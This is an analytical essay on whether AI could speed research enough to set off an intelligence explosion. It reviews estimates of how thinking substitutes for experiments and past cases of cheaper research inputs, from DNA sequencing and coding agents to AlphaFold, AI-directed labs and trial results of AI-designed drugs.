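*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves experimental compute out of its model, noting that such compute could be a strong complement to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings as inconclusive. They doubt that anyone yet knows the right formula for how researchers, AI systems and experiments combine, and propose a simpler measurement of how much faster research goes when AI gets slightly better.

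They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. According to the studies they rely on, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the index by about 0.065 points. They also estimate that 1 per cent more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1 per cent better. For one improvement to lead to another at least as large, each point on the index must make AI research about 15 per cent more productive (1 ÷ 0.065). Progress would then speed up even without more people or computers.

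Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 per cent a point since coding agents arrived, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. That is below the threshold, but they think the gain has been rising.

This approach can be used to judge the present without knowing σ, but predicting the future still requires it. Suppose thinking and computing start with equal weights, so that 1 per cent more thinking speeds research up by 0.5 per cent. After a hundredfold increase in thinking, another 1 per cent would still add 0.5 per cent if σ were 1, but only 0.28 per cent if σ were 0.83 and 0.01 per cent if σ were 0.5. AI research could therefore cross the 15 per cent threshold and soon fall below it again.

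### The plausible range and a better experiment

| Source | What it compares | σ | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadpoor and Jones | Members of the same team | 0.5 | −1 |
| Growiec and colleagues | R&D labour and R&D capital | 0.6 to 0.8 | −0.67 to −0.25 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Researchers' ability and computing | About 1 | About 0 |
| Whitfill and Wu, amount of computing | Staff and computing | 2.58 | 0.61 |
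| The same, with other computing prices | Staff and computing | 0.89 | −0.12 |
| Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments | Staff and large experiments | About 0 | Minus infinity |
| Erdil and Barnett | Labour and capital in manufacturing | 0.7 | −0.43 |
| Davidson | Thinking and computing (a judgement) | 0.83 to 1 | −0.2 to 0 |

For laboratory research, a σ of 0.5 to 0.8 is a reasonable working range, although both ends come from studies of something other than thinking and experiments. Values near 1 are more plausible over decades. For AI research, the estimates run from zero to 2.58, and they leave open whether computing sets a ceiling. Both extremes look doubtful, because zero fits badly with a decade of steady progress in algorithms and the 2.58 result disappears when a different price for computing is used. Excluding them leaves a range, more a judgement than a measurement, of roughly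 0.5 to slightly above 1.

An experiment could narrow the range much faster than more historical data of the same kind. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI developers give research teams random amounts of labour and computing for experiments. Because this would be expensive, they propose using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

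The survey would be cheap, but we would probably learn little from it, because a doubling produces such similar speedups at different values of σ. AI labour is the better choice, partly because of cost and partly because a developer could give some teams a hundred times as much of it, which no company could do with people. The results would still describe only the short run, before teams had learned to work differently.

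Jones suggests something similar for other fields, with researchers varying the inputs to each task in an AI benchmark and measuring the effect on the final result. This would work best where a computer can run the whole project. For laboratory science, a facility like Diamond could hold a lottery for extra instrument time among equally good proposals, and a separate lottery for a very large supply of AI analysis. σ would be below 1 if the analysis raised output by a larger percentage for teams with extra instrument time, and about 1 if the percentage was the same with or without the extra time.

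## What happened when one part of research became much cheaper

Lotteries like these would take years to produce results, but a few research inputs have already become thousands of times cheaper, and what happened next is a rough check on the theory. Benjamin Jones suggests asking whether progress explodes once people become vastly better at some important research task. If it doesn't, he argues, bottlenecks are probably strong and σ is well below 1.

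### Calculation, DNA sequencing and drug screening

Jones said in his San Francisco talk that the amount of calculation a dollar buys grew by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades. Total factor productivity, the economy's output for a given amount of labour and capital, only about tripled. Jones blames bottlenecks such as restaurants, schools and construction, which have changed far less than computers and take up much more of people's spending.

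However, an economy without bottlenecks could have produced the same figures. If σ were exactly 1 and computing took a steady 3 per cent of costs, a 10^17-fold gain would multiply output by 10^(17 × 0.03), or about 3.2. Jones's test can't distinguish a strong bottleneck from an input that started as a small share of costs.

Economics research is a better test, because calculation is central to it. Jones says the matrix calculations for one large statistical regression would take him a lifetime by hand but take his computer a minute. He doubts that economists learn ten times as fast as they used to, though he admits this is hard to measure. If σ were 1, research should have sped up tenfold wherever calculation made up at least 6 per cent of its costs. Empirical economists may well have spent that much on computer time and assistants in the 1970s, so this case suggests that σ is below 1.

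But this σ measures substitution between different kinds of thinking. According to Jones, economists now lack good theories and research designs that could settle important questions, and more calculation doesn't supply either. The ceilings calculated earlier assume that every cognitive task becomes free, including inventing theories, whereas computers made only calculation free.

The economist Bronwyn Hall (2025), in a published comment on Jones's paper, uses the example of particle physics. According to Jones, she describes how computing transformed some of the field's key tasks while people still did a large share of the important ones. One reason is that new tools create new tasks for people. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* gives examples that fit her point. Physicists had to develop new ways to manage, share and analyse very large amounts of data, and at the Large Hadron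 Collider, CERN's main accelerator, separate teams run detectors of different designs so that each can check the other's findings.

Hall's point is a problem for any forecast that starts from a fixed list of research tasks. If AI takes over 90 per cent of today's tasks, people will do more than the remaining 10 per cent, because the list will have grown. AI could presumably take over many of the new tasks too, if they consist of thinking, but it would need robots to build a second detector.

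DNA sequencing got cheaper by a smaller factor than calculation, but over a much shorter time. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, a roughly 180,000-fold fall. The American drug regulator approved about 24 new drugs a year in the 2000s and about 46 a year between 2015 and 2024. Sequencing can account for only part of that increase, since companies also spent much more on research. New drugs are also a narrow measure of the value of sequencing, because doctors use it to diagnose rare diseases and epidemiologists use it to trace outbreaks.

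The limiting step moved from reading DNA to understanding it. The geneticist Elaine Mardis titled a 2010 article *The $1,000 genome, the $100,000 analysis?*, and the institute's cost figures leave out most of that analysis. According to the OECD, automated sequencing created demand for new scientific skills and a new discipline, bioinformatics. Cheaper sequencing made thinking scarce, whereas forecasters expect AI to make thinking cheap and physical inputs scarce. If AI now makes the analysis cheap as well, the next shortage will probably be of experiments that show what a particular gene does.

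High-throughput screening made a different step cheaper. Robots test hundreds of thousands of chemical compounds against a protein involved in a disease to find ones that affect it. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, estimated that the cost of such tests had fallen about tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet the number of new drugs per billion dollars of R&D, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010.

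Screening may still have helped, and the decline might have been steeper without it. Regulators became more cautious over the same period, and each new drug had to improve on a growing stock of good old ones. But companies spend most of their drug development money on trials, and screening was never the main expense. A compound that blocks a protein in a dish often does nothing for a patient, and companies find this out only in trials.

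### Cheaper code

Programmers are going through a similar change now, and researchers can track it almost weekly. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

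| What the developers produced | Output as a multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. If the developers worked the same hours as before, human time per line of code fell by 94 per cent, but human time per release fell by only 23 per cent. People still had to review the code, fit it into the rest of the program and decide when it was ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which is lower than almost any estimate for research.

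The 180 per cent figure is an average of individual percentage changes, so someone who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as someone who goes from 20 to 60. The most active quarter of developers gained much less, about 90 per cent if their gains from the three generations of tools are added together. The release figure covers only developers who had already published releases. Among adopters of Claude Code, there were 2,800 of them, compared with 17,346 people in the analysis of commits. Part of the gap between commits and releases could therefore come from comparing different groups of developers.

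The sample of adopters also ends in December 2025. Early Claude Code users' gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, late that year, so the figures for newer models may well be higher.

People don't necessarily use more software when more is released. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps rose quickly in Apple's App Store and Chrome's Web Store, more slowly on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones, and the data can't show which.

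Other measurements of the effect on code vary widely. *Who is using AI to code* (2026) tracked 160,097 developers and estimated that AI raised their quarterly code contributions by only 3.6 per cent, although AI wrote 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States. This estimate probably differs from that of Demirer and colleagues partly because they measured the effect on people who had adopted AI tools, many of whom had written little code before.

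*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked the engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. The company gave them unlimited use of commercial AI tools.

Pull requests per developer had roughly doubled by April 2026, ten months after the announcement. They rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with practice. After adjusting for company-wide changes in each month, He and colleagues attribute a 1.5-fold increase to AI at the developers' actual level of use. Longer working time explains at most a fifth of the gain, and the extra pull requests were larger than the old ones, so the engineers weren't simply splitting the same work into smaller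 pieces. But the engineers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them, so the exact effect is uncertain.

Review became the limiting step here too. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The company got past this bottleneck partly by automating review and partly by checking less. Within months, automated reviewers were covering more pull requests than people were, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. The share of changes that engineers later undid or repaired didn't rise, which suggests that quality held up, although some faults take years to appear.

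In software, the steps that held output back were mostly cognitive labour, so better AI can take them over in turn. A drug company could not hand over a clinical trial in the same way. The gap between commits and releases may therefore shrink, and it is weak evidence of how far research could speed up if all thinking were free. In a laboratory, the limiting steps are often physical and mistakes are harder to undo. A programmer can test a change in seconds and reverse it, but a biologist who gives mice the wrong dose loses the mice. Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply to other fields, because software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI.

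### Whether better thinking saves experiments

None of these cases settles whether better thinking could reduce the need for experiments, which is the main objection to a low ceiling. Agrawal and colleagues describe AI's main contribution to science as a better search through huge numbers of possible combinations, such as molecules or materials. A scientist who can predict which combinations will fail doesn't have to test them.

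AI could lower the cost of experiments in several ways. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 compounds at $1,000 each to find one worth developing. If AI predictions let it find the same compound after 20 tests, its bill falls from $100,000 to $20,000. If robots run all 100 tests for $200 each, the bill falls by the same amount, but through better machines, without any better thinking. The laboratory could also still spend $100,000 but choose a test that predicts more accurately what will happen in patients. That would save nothing at first, but could save far more than $80,000 later if the compound succeeded in trials.

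In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Scannell and Bosley calculate the potential value of better tests, measuring a test's quality by the correlation between its results and the outcome in patients. When few candidates are good drugs, raising that correlation by 0.1 can help as much as making the tests ten or even a hundred times cheaper. This may explain why cheap screening achieved so little, and it is a reason to expect more from AI than from robots.

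**Protein structures.** AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Finding a shape by experiment can take months or years. Scientists had worked out roughly 200,000 structures that way by 2022, when DeepMind and its partners published predictions for more than 200 million. When a biologist needs only an approximate shape, thinking, or at least computing, replaces the laboratory work entirely.

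Even so, structural biologists kept doing experiments. The Innovation Growth Lab, in an analysis that DeepMind commissioned, found that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures than comparable researchers who didn't. Predictions make experiments easier to interpret and help scientists choose which to attempt. Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with 102 experimental maps of protein crystals and concluded that predictions speed up experiments but don't replace them, because even high-confidence predictions can get important details wrong.

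Jones regards AlphaFold as a radical gain in a narrow task, predicting a protein's structure. A drug designer also needs to know how the protein behaves in a living cell, which compounds affect it, and whether they are safe. Finding out most of this still requires experiments.

Atomwise, an AI drug discovery company, reported in 2024 that it and its academic partners had looked for compounds that act on 318 proteins and found some for 235. Software ranked a huge library of molecules, and the laboratories tested tens to hundreds for each protein instead of hundreds of thousands. However, the company compared its success rate with typical results from robotic screening rather than running both methods on the same proteins.

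Another such company, Insilico Medicine, says that it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules to arrive at a drug candidate. It says this takes 12 to 18 months, compared with an industry norm of two and a half to four years. Companies that raise money on such figures have a strong incentive to choose a flattering comparison, but that is unlikely to explain all of a difference this large.

### Laboratories that AI directs

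In an AI-directed laboratory, software chooses each experiment based on earlier results and robots carry it out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that compared this approach with a simpler way of choosing experiments. In the median comparison, the simpler method needed six times as many experiments to reach the same result. The advantage tended to grow with the number of ingredients or settings to adjust.

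That is the most direct evidence that better choices can replace experiments, but the comparison was often with random selection. An experienced chemist doesn't choose at random, so the saving compared with a good human team is probably smaller. The studies also cover problems that suit the method, where the goal is a single number, such as a yield, and each test is quick.

Recent results have mostly come from laboratories that did more experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the language model GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for Ginkgo's robots over six rounds. The aim was to make a protein cheaply outside living cells, and the cost fell to 40 per cent below the best earlier result. The companies tested their recipes mainly on one standard protein, and people still prepared the chemicals. The companies also had no comparison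 team using the same robots without AI, so much of the improvement may have come from the robots.

Researchers at MIT reported in 2025 that their system, CRESt, had explored more than 900 mixtures and run 3,500 tests in three months to find a better fuel cell catalyst. The best one delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. This result doesn't show how many tests a chemist would have needed to find it.

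Engineers at North Carolina State University made experiments faster. Their automated laboratory used to wait for each chemical reaction to settle before measuring it. In 2025 they reported that by changing the mixture continuously and measuring it as it flowed, they collected at least ten times as much data in the same time. Each data point therefore needed much less laboratory time, which is a physical input to research. The comparison is fair because it used the same kind of laboratory with and without the change.

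In materials science, AI has also lengthened the list of things to test. Jones says that GNoME, another DeepMind system, suggested about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew. Someone still has to make each material and find out whether it is useful. In 2025, MIT disowned a 2024 paper that claimed large gains in materials discovery from AI at an American company. MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data, so the paper is not evidence for either side.

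A sixfold saving in experiments would help drug companies much less if it did not extend to human trials. If the work before trials needed only a sixth as many physical inputs, the gain from free thinking would rise from 1.7-fold to about 2.2-fold, assuming that physical costs divide between laboratory work and trials in the same 31 to 69 ratio as total spending. If trials also needed only a sixth as many, the gain would rise to 10-fold. So most of the potential gain depends on whether AI can shrink trials or improve the drugs that enter them.

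### AI-designed drugs in patients

Jayatunga and colleagues, most of them at the Boston Consulting Group, counted the results to the end of 2023 in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). The table compares them with the older industry averages from DiMasi and colleagues' study of drug costs.

| Trial phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Industry average |
|---|---|---|
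| Phase 1 (mainly safety) | 21 of 24 (88%) | About 60% |
| Phase 2 (first signs that the drug works) | 4 of 10 (40%) | About 35% |

The phase 1 result is probably not luck, but it may not be due to AI alone. The count includes existing drugs that AI matched to new diseases, and some of those drugs had already proved safe. Small companies may also be more willing than large ones to move a drug into the next phase. The phase 2 result covers only ten drugs, so the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 12 and 74 per cent.

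Raising the success rate in phase 2 would cut costs much more than raising it in phase 1. Based on DiMasi and colleagues' figures, trial spending per approved drug would fall by only about 7 per cent if 88 per cent of drugs passed phase 1 and nothing else changed, because most of the additional drugs would fail in later, more expensive trials. Doubling the phase 2 success rate from 35 to 70 per cent would instead cut spending per approved drug by about 27 per cent.

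There is a precedent for raising the success rate of drug trials by choosing them better. Minikel and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, looked back at thousands of drug programmes and found that those with human genetic evidence linking the drug's target to the disease were 2.6 times as likely to go from phase 1 to approval. Cheap DNA analysis supplied much of that evidence. This indirect benefit of cheaper sequencing came from better-chosen trials rather than from cheaper ones, and a count of new drugs hardly reveals it. But genetic evidence wasn't assigned at random, so the programmes that had it may have differed in other ways, and it exists for only a minority of targets.

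Individual AI-designed drugs have had mixed results since the 2023 count. Insilico used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal lung disease. In a company-sponsored trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on a placebo. That year Recursion, which uses AI to find new uses for existing compounds, dropped a drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels. An early trial of 62 patients had looked promising, but longer treatment didn't confirm the benefit.

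About 80 phase 2 programmes would have to be completed to reliably tell a true success rate of 50 per cent from the old average of 35. AI companies can design molecules quickly, but each programme still needs patients and usually takes a year or more.
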